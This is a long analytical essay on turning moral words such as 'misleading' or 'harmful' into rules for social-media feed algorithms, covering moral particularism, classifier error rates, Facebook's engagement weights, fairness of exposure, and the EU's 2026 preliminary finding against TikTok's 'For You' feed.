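The claim that no finite set of principles can capture moral judgement owes most to John McDowell's 1979 article "Virtue and Reason". McDowell agreed with Aristotle that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), he wrote that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds the historical argument that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles for centuries, yet no principle has won wide agreement.

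Part of McDowell's case comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Someone who has learned a word can apply it to new things, and a further rule can't fully explain this ability, because the person would also have to know how to apply that rule. But this argument covers every concept, moral or not. It implies that "spam" can't be reduced to rules any more than "cruel" can, yet spam filters are useful. If moral words are a special problem for software, there must be another reason.

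Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends holism about reasons. On this view, as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* reports it, a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the graphic violence in a video of dead civilians in a street counts against showing it in a ten-year-old's feed, but counts in favour of showing it to a lawyer searching for evidence of war crimes, because the violence is what makes the video worth finding.

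Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that affect them. The lawyer's purpose is an enabler, because without it the violence would not be a reason to show the video. Proof that actors had staged the scene would be a defeater, because the violence would no longer be evidence of a crime. A confirmed date and place would be an intensifier, because it would strengthen the existing reason.

A score with one fixed weight for graphic violence must rank a violent video wrongly either in a child's feed or in a search for evidence of war crimes, because the weight is either positive or negative. Designers could make the weight depend on the context, setting it at −5 for the child's feed and +5 for the search. X already does something like this with its bonus for replies between mutual followers.

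Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, the leading critics of the argument from holism, make the same point about principles in general. They argue that holism shows a principle may have to mention its context, but not that the principle can't be stated. They read Kant as a holist who was also firmly committed to principles. For Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

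Particularists can answer that the list of contexts has no end. A fifteen-year-old writing a history essay is both a child and a person searching for evidence. A woman looking for her missing brother may need to find the video and may also be badly hurt by it. A militia that posts the video to boast has supplied evidence against itself. Each case seems to need another clause in the rule. Dancy accepts that holism is logically consistent with a complete set of principles, but he thinks the existence of such a set would be a "cosmic accident".

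McKeever and Ridge reply that some people judge new cases reliably, which would be hard to explain if morality had no pattern. They conclude that only a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and that a finite number of conditions enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. In *A Matter of Principle* (2007), a review of both sides' main books, Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other fields without such principles, and he doubts that anyone is as wise as the argument requires. McKeever and Ridge report these objections fairly in their own entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

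Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the pattern may be impossible to write down. Grammar is a useful comparison, which they also make for a related purpose. Because a language has rules, fluent speakers can tell at once that a sentence they have never heard is ungrammatical, yet linguists have never written a complete grammar of English. A legislator can do little with a moral pattern that exists only in the habits of good judges, but an engineer might do more with it, because software can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating it.

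Another way to keep a code short is to leave its exceptions unlisted. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, starts from familiar principles that need some sharpening, such as "don't hurt people", which has an exception for self-defence. He defends hedged principles, which allow for exceptions in general terms. On his account, the hedge refers to whatever makes the feature named in the principle matter. Graphic violence might count against a video because it distresses people who did not choose to see it. The hedged principle would then apply to the child's feed but not to the lawyer's search, without a separate clause for lawyers.

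The hedge is an improvement for a human reader, who can usually tell when the point of a principle doesn't apply. A filter can't check this the way it can look up a viewer's age. Hedges also weaken Hooker's argument from predictability, since an author may not know how somebody else will apply them. A hedged principle is closer to a standard than to a rule, and has the advantages and disadvantages of a standard.

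### Words with unclear edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a limit on written rules that comes from language and would remain even if everyone agreed about morality. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a general word has a core of settled cases and an edge of unsettled ones. He argued that drafters can't settle every case in advance because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't yet decided what they want in those situations. For example, they don't have to choose between quiet and children's play until someone brings a toy car to the park.

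"Misleading" also has clear cases. A post that gives the wrong election date to keep people at home is misleading by any definition. A rule against misleading posts is hard to apply to satire, early scientific dissent and selective statistics.

Suppose a rule bans misleading posts, and a satirical article reports that a minister has outlawed rain. Regular readers of the site know it is a joke, but when somebody posts a screenshot without the site's name and with a more believable headline, some people take it as news. The rule doesn't specify whether "misleading" depends on what the post's author intended, what most readers would believe, or what this reader is likely to believe. Only the last test depends on who sees the post, and under it the same article could be acceptable in one feed and banned in another.

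The history of stomach ulcers illustrates Hart's point about ignorance of the facts. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many ulcers, which most specialists blamed on stress and acid. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If they had posted their theory on a social network in 1983, a moderator who compared it with expert opinion, the best test available at the time, would have found it misleading. But a rule that exempted dissent would let through a lot of nonsense, because most people who contradict the experts about medicine are wrong.

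A true statistic can mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose a town has 90,000 vaccinated residents, of whom nine die of a disease, and 10,000 unvaccinated residents, of whom five die. A post that reads "Most of the people who died were vaccinated" is true, but the unvaccinated were five times as likely to die. A ban on false statements would not cover this post, while a ban on leaving out relevant facts would also cover almost every other short post about a complicated subject.

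More specific principles can reduce the number of cases that rules leave to judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the principle that criminals should receive only the punishment they deserve, which is too abstract to apply until somebody adds that punishment should be proportional to the crime. A platform could similarly add that posts comparing deaths between groups must give the size of each group. That rule would settle the vaccine post but not the other two.

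Hart's claim is more modest than McDowell's. He thought that rules settle most ordinary cases and that officials should use their discretion on the rest. In a court, the official is a judge who hears both sides and publishes reasons. On a feed, the decision usually falls to a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Its output settles the same choice between competing aims, but often without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

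### What a machine has besides its principles

The premise that a machine has only its principles to guide it was doubtful in 2015 and is plainly false of many machines now. Purves and his co-authors relied on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. *Should we stop killer robots* replies that programmers can instruct a machine to work out its own principles from many sample cases. Such a machine still runs on step-by-step instructions, but they describe how to learn and contain no moral principles. Language models are machines of this kind, and they can also interpret principles written in ordinary words.

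The premise is still true of a simple filter, so in X's For You feed the argument applies to the filters but not to the trained network. Many systems also include people. MedEthEx depends on a health worker who can recognise a frightened patient, and a platform can pass doubtful cases to its staff.

Wallach didn't think moral theory would be enough. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he lists other abilities that he and his colleagues discussed, including emotion, empathy and an understanding of what other people think. A machine probably doesn't need to feel anything to rank posts well, but it does need some way to predict how a post will affect the person who sees it, and engagement is a poor guide to that.

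Software that learns avoids the argument, but it loses some benefits of explicit principles. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two reasons for preferring such principles: people can predict what the machine will do, and they can examine how it reached a decision. These are also the main reasons for wanting written rules for feeds. A trained network may handle the war-crimes video better than any filter, and still leave its designers unable to explain why or to predict what it will do with the next one.

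What the network learns depends on its examples. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or principles that somebody can reasonably defend. Observing behaviour reveals only the preferences. AIhub makes a similar objection to bottom-up design, which infers what is ethical from what is popular or commonly accepted. Feeds face this problem in practice because they are usually trained on records of what people clicked on. Designers could instead use experts' considered judgements, as the Andersons did, but they would then have to choose the experts.

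*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* proposes that machines follow explicit principles only where the answers are fairly uncontroversial. For feeds, such principles would cover the false election date but not the ulcer theory. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't resolve most of the public argument about feeds, which is mainly about controversial cases.

### Sometimes wrong, but compared with what?

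Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, similarly concluded that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any machine, and the complexity of the world.

This account is now partly out of date, because language models routinely follow arguments and explain jokes, which software could not do reliably in 2014. The other causes are less dated. People still disagree about ethics, and no computer can trace everything that follows from showing a post to a million people, some of whom will act on it. Brundage added that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to produce good results for society. For example, a platform could install a perfect moral filter and apply it only to advertisements.

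A machine's mistakes are a weak objection to using it if the alternative makes more of them. *Should we stop killer robots* compares a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and makes factual mistakes, with a weapon that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that avoiding mistakes takes more than good moral judgement. Purves and his colleagues had anticipated this argument and answered that someone who kills in war must also act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. But they allowed that a weapon that made far fewer mistakes might still be justified.

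The answer about right reasons is much weaker for feeds. A person whose feed stops recommending fake cancer cures has little reason to complain that the software didn't do it out of concern for her. And because no wise judge ranks posts today, a public code only has to be better than ranking by predicted engagement without one.

A rule can reduce mistakes and still make a feed worse. Suppose a feed would otherwise show 1,000 misleading posts, and a rule removes 600 of them along with 100 honest ones. The rule cuts mistakes from 1,000 to 500. But if hiding an honest post is more than six times as bad as showing a misleading one, the rule has made the feed worse. Software can't determine that ratio, and people who care most about free speech will set it higher than people who care most about public health.

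Research from other fields gives some support for using rules. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that simple rules outperform expert judgement in much of the literature comparing the two. This evidence applies only partly to ethics, because researchers can check a medical prediction against what later happened to the patient, but no later event shows whether a feed should have demoted a satirical post.

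A better argument for written rules starts from McKeever and Ridge's claim that principles adopted in advance protect against special pleading, in which people sincerely interpret their duties in ways that suit themselves. Dancy answers that the remedy is to look at the case again as hard as one can. That may be good advice for a conscientious individual, but a company that earns money from every minute people spend on its feed will probably look again and conclude that the profitable post is harmless. If there is a published rule, outsiders can at least check the company's decision against it.

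*Moral Particularism*, Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls moral principles at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and warns that they can lead people into error. On a large platform, such errors also spread further than a human judge's. Marshall and Warren could have sent their paper to another journal if one editor had wrongly rejected it, but a filter that made the same mistake would have hidden their theory, and every post that agreed with it, from everyone on the network.

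## Turning words such as "harmful" into limits an algorithm can follow

A filter that hides misleading posts starts with a word in a company's policy. Before software can act on that word, people have to define it, collect examples, train a classifier on them and decide what to do with the posts it flags. Some of the word's meaning is lost at each step, as in this invented example of a platform that wants to limit misleading health posts.

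| Step | Example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A false claim about what a treatment does" | True statistics that give a false impression |
| Labelled examples | Three people judge each of 20,000 posts, and the majority decides | The reasons for a two-to-one split |
| Classifier | A program estimates how likely the labellers would be to call a new post misleading | Facts missing from the post, such as the name of the satirical site it came from |
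| Threshold | The platform acts on any post with an estimate of 0.8 or more | The difference between 0.81 and 0.99 |
| Action | The software halves the post's score | Whether this particular reader would have believed it |

Some of these losses don't show up in tests, because engineers usually test a classifier against labels that people made with the same definition. Suppose the definition covers only three-quarters of the posts that mislead people about health, and the classifier finds 88% of the posts that fit the definition. If it misses all the misleading posts that don't fit, it finds 66% of the misleading posts overall, but its test result is still 88%.

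A definition can also be easy for a computer to apply but still be a poor one. Gizmodo's published list of internal Facebook documents includes a 2021 warning about demotions, which lower a post's place in the feed. According to the warning, some demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. A computer can check an address easily, but a site with a bad record sometimes publishes a good article.

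Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between two kinds of mistake, because a lower threshold hides more honest posts and a higher one lets through more misleading ones.

### Why most flagged posts can be innocent

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are misleading. Its classifier catches 88% of the misleading posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (its false-alarm rate).

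| | Misleading | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,800 | 19,800 | 28,600 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 970,200 | 971,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misleading. Here it is 8,800 out of 28,600, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. The company could truthfully advertise that its classifier labels about 98% of all posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99%.

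Precision is low because there are 99 honest posts for every misleading one, so even a low false-alarm rate flags many honest posts. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and recall to 70%, precision would rise to 41%, but the classifier would miss 3,000 misleading posts instead of 1,200. The platform could also run the classifier only where misleading posts are more common, such as among posts that users have reported. If 10% of those posts were misleading, the original classifier would have a precision of 83%.

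Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged posts and how bad each kind of mistake is. A platform that removes every flagged post hides 2.25 honest posts for each misleading one. Staff could check the flagged posts first, but at a minute each, 28,600 posts would take one person about 60 eight-hour days. A rule that bans misleading posts without setting an acceptable error rate leaves these decisions to the company.

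### A limit on total harm

A filter tests each post separately. A platform could instead limit the total harm in a feed and fill the feed with the most valuable posts that stay within the limit. In symbols, the software has to

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … subject to h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … ≤ H

where v is a post's value, h is its harm, x is 1 if the feed includes the post and 0 if it doesn't, and H is the limit. Suppose the feed has room for two of the four posts below, and H is 4.

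| Post | Value | Harm | Value − 0.9 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4.6 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5.3 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |

Without a limit, the software would choose A and B, with a value of 18 and a harm of 9. A's harm alone exceeds the limit. Of the pairs without A, B and C have the highest value, 14, and their harm is exactly 4.

The platform could also get B and C with a penalty, by subtracting 0.9 points for each unit of harm and taking the two highest scores. Any penalty between 0.8 and 1 would give the same result. A weighted score with a negative weight for predicted reports works this way.

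However, the right penalty depends on the other posts in the pool. Suppose the next pool contains three posts with values of 9, 8 and 7 and harms of 3, 1 and 0. The limit allows the first two. With a penalty of 0.9, the algorithm picks the last two, giving up two points of value to reduce harm that the rule permitted. It would pick the first two only if the penalty were below two-thirds. In some pools, no fixed penalty reliably picks the best pair within the limit. If a post with a value of 7 and a harm of 2 replaces C in the table, that pair is B and D. Any penalty below 1 gives a total harm of at least 5, and any penalty above 1 leads the algorithm to pick the new post and D, which are worth a point less than B and D.

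A limit therefore works better in a written rule than a penalty does, because "no more than 4" means the same thing whatever people have posted that day. If an engineer implements the limit as a fixed weight, the algorithm will sometimes exceed it.

Penalties that multiply a score can fail when scores have no upper limit. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that the feed's scores had no maximum. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook could demote a post by halving its score, but a post cut from a billion to half a billion would still appear at the top of the feed.

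Both methods also depend on how well the platform measures harm. If it mistakenly gives A a harm of 1, A and B appear to have a total harm of 4, and the software chooses them. Their real harm is 9, more than twice the limit. Overestimating A's harm would have changed nothing, because A was already too harmful to include. Errors therefore don't cancel out. Software that searches for the highest total value tends to select valuable posts whose harm the platform has underestimated, and a large pool contains many of them. People who want an audience can also learn which harmful posts the platform scores too low and write more of them.

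A measure of this kind is a proxy, which stands in for something important that nobody can measure directly. Platforms need proxies for value as well as harm. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that a news recommender that bans false information still needs a way to select among true stories. They suggest that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good. Platforms have mostly used engagement to define the good.

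### Clicks as evidence of what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that engagement can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy. The paper starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it.

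The model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and treats the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each item with probability q. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

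session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items she watched because she couldn't stop. If v is 1.6, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0, the average session is five items long and has a net benefit of 3. The platform can lengthen the average session by raising either q or p.

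| Average session | Benefit if posts stay interesting for longer (higher q) | Benefit if posts are harder to stop watching (higher p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 3 | 3 |
| 6 items | 3.6 | 2 |
| 8 items | 4.8 | 0 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell which column it is in. If it keeps raising p beyond the last row, a visit becomes worse than no visit and the user quits. The company would see engagement grow steadily until the user suddenly left. An independent developer who reordered the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem, because they would have only the same records of behaviour.

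This doesn't make engaging posts bad. In another of the model's examples, posts become more worthwhile as they become more tempting, and users benefit up to a point. A rule that simply reduced the time people spend would be as crude as one that increased it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn more from small amounts of additional data. Survey answers are an obvious candidate. The assumption that the thoughtful side is always right is questionable. Someone who meant to read for ten minutes and happily spent an hour catching up with old friends may have planned too strictly.

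### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a poor proxy with a better one. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced for the News Feed team that the feed would favour posts that start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company also had a less publicised motive. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

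In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz uses internal documents to trace how Facebook turned "meaningful" into a number in little more than a month. Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments. The scale for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, 15 for a reply to an event invitation and 30 for a "significant" comment. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The company could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people interacting only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

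The scale scored comments without regard to their content. "You are a complete idiot" has five different words, so it would count as significant, but "Congratulations, Anna" would not. Ten insults of that length between strangers would earn 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes at full value. Mosseri's announcement had excluded "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but a post can start a quarrel without asking for comments.

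The change worked by several of the company's own measures. The fall in comments slowed and more people used Facebook each day. The documents conflict on how the change affected the time people spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on the platform, but according to a later note quoted by Metz, the change increased the time they spent looking at the feed. When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

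Publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were doing best. One about the faults of white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook for what they published, but the company's researchers found supporting evidence. Links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

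D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They showed people a ranked list of news articles, let them click on one and highlight it if they wished, and updated the ranking after each person. People with extreme views highlighted articles more often. When the ranking rewarded highlights and was also personalised, extreme articles rose, and more moderate people then clicked on them too. Facebook's 2018 change arguably combined the same two features. The researchers tested the features only together in the experiment and used simulations to study their separate effects. They measured what people read, not what they came to believe.

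Facebook staff proposed several fixes, including removing the extra weight given to posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that this reduced false content about politics and health, and the company made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. An employee who briefed Zuckerberg on extending it wrote that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook had introduced that metric to improve people's well-being, which was also the purpose of the proposed change.

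The angry reaction had a similar history. Merrill and Oremus found the following weights in the documents, with a like worth 1 throughout.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

At first Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same weight, reasoning that choosing one showed a stronger response than a like. Zuckerberg even encouraged people to use the angry reaction for things they disliked, although this would bring them more such posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

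Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to Merrill and Oremus's account, arguing that engineers had to give the new buttons some weight and that it was reasonable to guess that stronger emotions should count for more. That is a fair defence of the 2017 decision, but it doesn't excuse the delay after 2019, when the company had the evidence and dropped a worldwide change at the last minute.

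Even the choice of zero was partly a judgement about public relations. A July 2020 document quoted by Metz records a discussion with the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Anger also isn't always a sign of a bad post. One employee argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. The meaning of a button also varies by place. In Myanmar, people take "haha" as an insult when the post isn't a joke.

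### A rule about exposure

A rule loses much less in translation if it concerns something the platform controls directly, such as an item's place in a list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as

exposure = (chance of place 1 × v₁) + (chance of place 2 × v₂) + …

where v₁ is the share of users who look at the first place, v₂ the share who look at the second, and so on.

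Their main example is a list of six applicants for a software job. The three men have an 81%, 80% and 79% chance of being relevant to an employer, and the three women have a 78%, 77% and 76% chance. If the software sorts by these figures, the men take the top three places. With a standard formula for how attention falls off down a list, the women then get about 45% less exposure on average, for a difference in relevance of three percentage points. (The text of the article puts the gap at 30%, but its formula gives 45%.)

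Singh and Joachims turn three ideas of fairness into equations. The first gives the two groups equal average exposure. The second makes exposure proportional to relevance, so the women would get about 4% less exposure than the men. The third makes each group's expected clicks proportional to its relevance. The software finds the most useful ranking that satisfies the chosen equation, much as it found the best pair of posts within the harm limit. No single order of six people gives the two groups equal exposure, so the software picks among several orders at random, with probabilities that make the groups' average exposure equal, although each employer still sees an unequal list.

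In this example, equal exposure lowers a standard measure of the list's usefulness to employers from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or by only about 0.4%. The loss would be much larger if one group had relevances of about 80% and the other about 2%, because the rule ignores relevance and would put an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place.

The equations are exact, but their inputs are estimates. A trained model estimates the applicants' relevance, and it may have learned from prejudiced employers. Exposure is also uncertain. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that looks different from its neighbours attracts more attention than its place would predict. Somebody also has to choose among the three equations, and Singh and Joachims don't claim that any of them is right for every use. Once a company has chosen one, anyone with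 its rankings and estimates can calculate whether it has complied, which would be impossible for a promise to show "meaningful" posts.

### Rulebooks for people

Some organisations have people apply the words, which preserves more of their meaning. Google does this to test its search engine. Its search quality raters use a public rulebook that reached 182 pages in its September 2025 edition, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Google (2024) says the rulebook mainly covers two ratings. Page Quality concerns the page itself, and Needs Met concerns how well a result serves the person who searched.

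Most of Google's instructions to raters are standards with examples. Raters judge a page's main content by its effort, originality, skill and accuracy, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* reproduces Google's explanations of all four. Translating a poem by hand shows high effort, while producing large amounts of text with unsupervised AI shows little or no effort. Skill doesn't always require expertise, so someone can show it by describing a new way they found to clear snow from a driveway. Other instructions are closer to strict rules. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* reports that raters must give the Lowest rating to a page that deceives people, for example with an invented author and an AI-generated portrait.

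These instructions are far more specific than the general ranking principles Google has since published. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* lists putting users first as one of those principles. But the instructions don't remove the difficulties with the word "misleading". On subjects that could seriously affect people's lives, a page must agree with established expert consensus to count as accurate, a test that Marshall and Warren's theory of ulcers would have failed in 1983.

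Google says that in a typical test, a rater compares results from the current version of its search engine side by side with results from a proposed version. The rulebook therefore helps Google decide which version to keep. A low rating doesn't move a page down the results, but ratings of a small sample can affect every later search.

The drawback is that the rulebook doesn't guarantee how any particular page will rank. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google said it is "not a guide for search ranking" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026). The ranking software still needs proxies for effort and honesty. Google warns site owners that its automated systems treat pages with fake author profiles as untrustworthy, but the warning doesn't explain how those systems recognise a fake.

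Public broadcasters can put human judgement into the ranking, because a newsroom produces few enough items for editors to score them all. At Swedish Radio, editors score each news item on its importance, how long it will stay relevant, and how well it serves the broadcaster's public-service aims, such as reporting from the scene. Software uses the scores to order the news online, so a report on pension law can rank above a story about a celebrity's divorce that more people would click on.

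Editors can disagree about scores or be generous to their own stories, but they can also explain their scores and correct them. Scoring by editors doesn't scale to a social network. If each post took ten seconds, scoring the 500 million that Twitter reported receiving each day would take about 174,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A network of that size could have editors score a sample and train a classifier to imitate them, but the classifier would add false alarms to the editors' disagreements.

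## Harm from a sequence of items that each obey the rules

Editors at Swedish Radio score news items one at a time, and most filters test posts the same way. Some harm comes only from seeing many similar posts, so testing each item separately can't limit it.

Suppose a video platform gives each video a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. One evening a girl sees 200 videos, of which 120 are about sadness or body image. Each of the 120 scores 0.3, so the filter passes them all. A limit of 0.25 would block these videos for everybody, including people who would see only one a month, while any limit of 0.3 or higher would let all 120 through. Changing the limit doesn't help because the filter scores each video on its own, and the 120th may differ from the first only in what the girl watched before it.

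A rule can set the missing limit by capping the theme's share of the feed. If the cap were one video in five, the girl would see at most 40 of the 120. The software would have to keep a record of what she had already seen and apply the cap after scoring. X's algorithm similarly lowers the score of an author's second post, but it counts posts by author instead of by theme, and only within a single batch.

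### What a cap has to specify

A cap needs a definition of the theme, and some themes are much easier to define than others. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), four people judged whether TikTok videos were about cooking, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants judged whether YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extreme, and their agreement was only 0.44. Sadness is probably closer to the second case, since it is unclear whether a song about a break-up, a widow's advice and a teenager crying into the camera belong to the same theme.

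Software then has to recognise the theme. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used found 79% of the cooking videos, so if it counted 40 in a feed, the feed would contain about 50. A platform can also weaken a cap by dividing the theme. If sadness and body image count separately, the girl could see 40 videos about each.

The cap also needs a window, the stretch of viewing over which the software counts. With separate windows of 200 videos, a feed could show 40 sad videos at the end of one window and 40 at the start of the next, which makes 80 in a row. A rolling window, which always covers the latest 200, prevents this but still allows 40 in a row. A second limit, such as two in any ten, would spread them out. A cap of one in five also allows more sad videos the more someone watches. Somebody who watches 1,000 videos in a day could see 200 sad ones, so a fixed daily limit would protect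 the heaviest users better.

The size of the cap is the hardest part to justify, because the right number depends on how harm grows with repetition. If harm is proportional to the number of videos, cutting 120 to 40 removes two-thirds of it. If harm grows with the square of the number, the same cut removes eight-ninths. If the first 150 videos do no harm, the cut prevents none. A platform could investigate by giving randomly chosen groups different caps and later asking people how they felt, though it would need to be careful about whom it left unprotected.

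A cap can also keep people from videos they want or find helpful. A man whose wife has just died may want an evening of videos about grief, and a woman recovering from an eating disorder may find other people's recovery videos helpful. A classifier that goes by subject would count both kinds of video against the limit. The platform could exempt videos that people search for and accounts they follow, as X does with some of its filters, but a teenager can also search for videos and follow accounts that make her worse.

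### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because of its "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the algorithm recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects that can be harmful when repeated endlessly, especially to minors and vulnerable adults. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

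Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately built the case on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. These included videos from the "SkinnyTok" trend and videos about what somebody eats in a day. One official described this as the "least harmful" category of content. The officials believe one such video may be harmless alone, but a chain of hundreds or thousands damages people's mental well-being.

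*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) connects the two parts of the finding to the DSA's duties to assess systemic risks (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35). The Commission accepts that TikTok identified some of the problems but thinks it failed to analyse them properly. It also thinks TikTok's measures to reduce the risks don't work, although Article 35 requires them to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* (Society for Computers & Law) summarises the criticism that the feed still repeats similar videos too often and that the "not interested" button may not change it enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users expressly choose.

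The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. These are mostly changes to what goes into the ranking, and they wouldn't guarantee any particular mix of videos. A user who presses "like" on every video about weight loss has stated a preference, and a feed that ignored viewing time could still show her little else. A cap on such videos would limit them directly and leave TikTok to decide how to comply.

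TikTok rejected the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture, as quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company also said it gives users direct control over what they see. The DSA entitles users to a feed without personalisation, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to a Commission official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026).

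TikTok can now examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer remedies. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking the rules and had not fined it. One of the earlier accusations was about addictive design.

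Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their testing tools, obtained internal documents, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. This is sensible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

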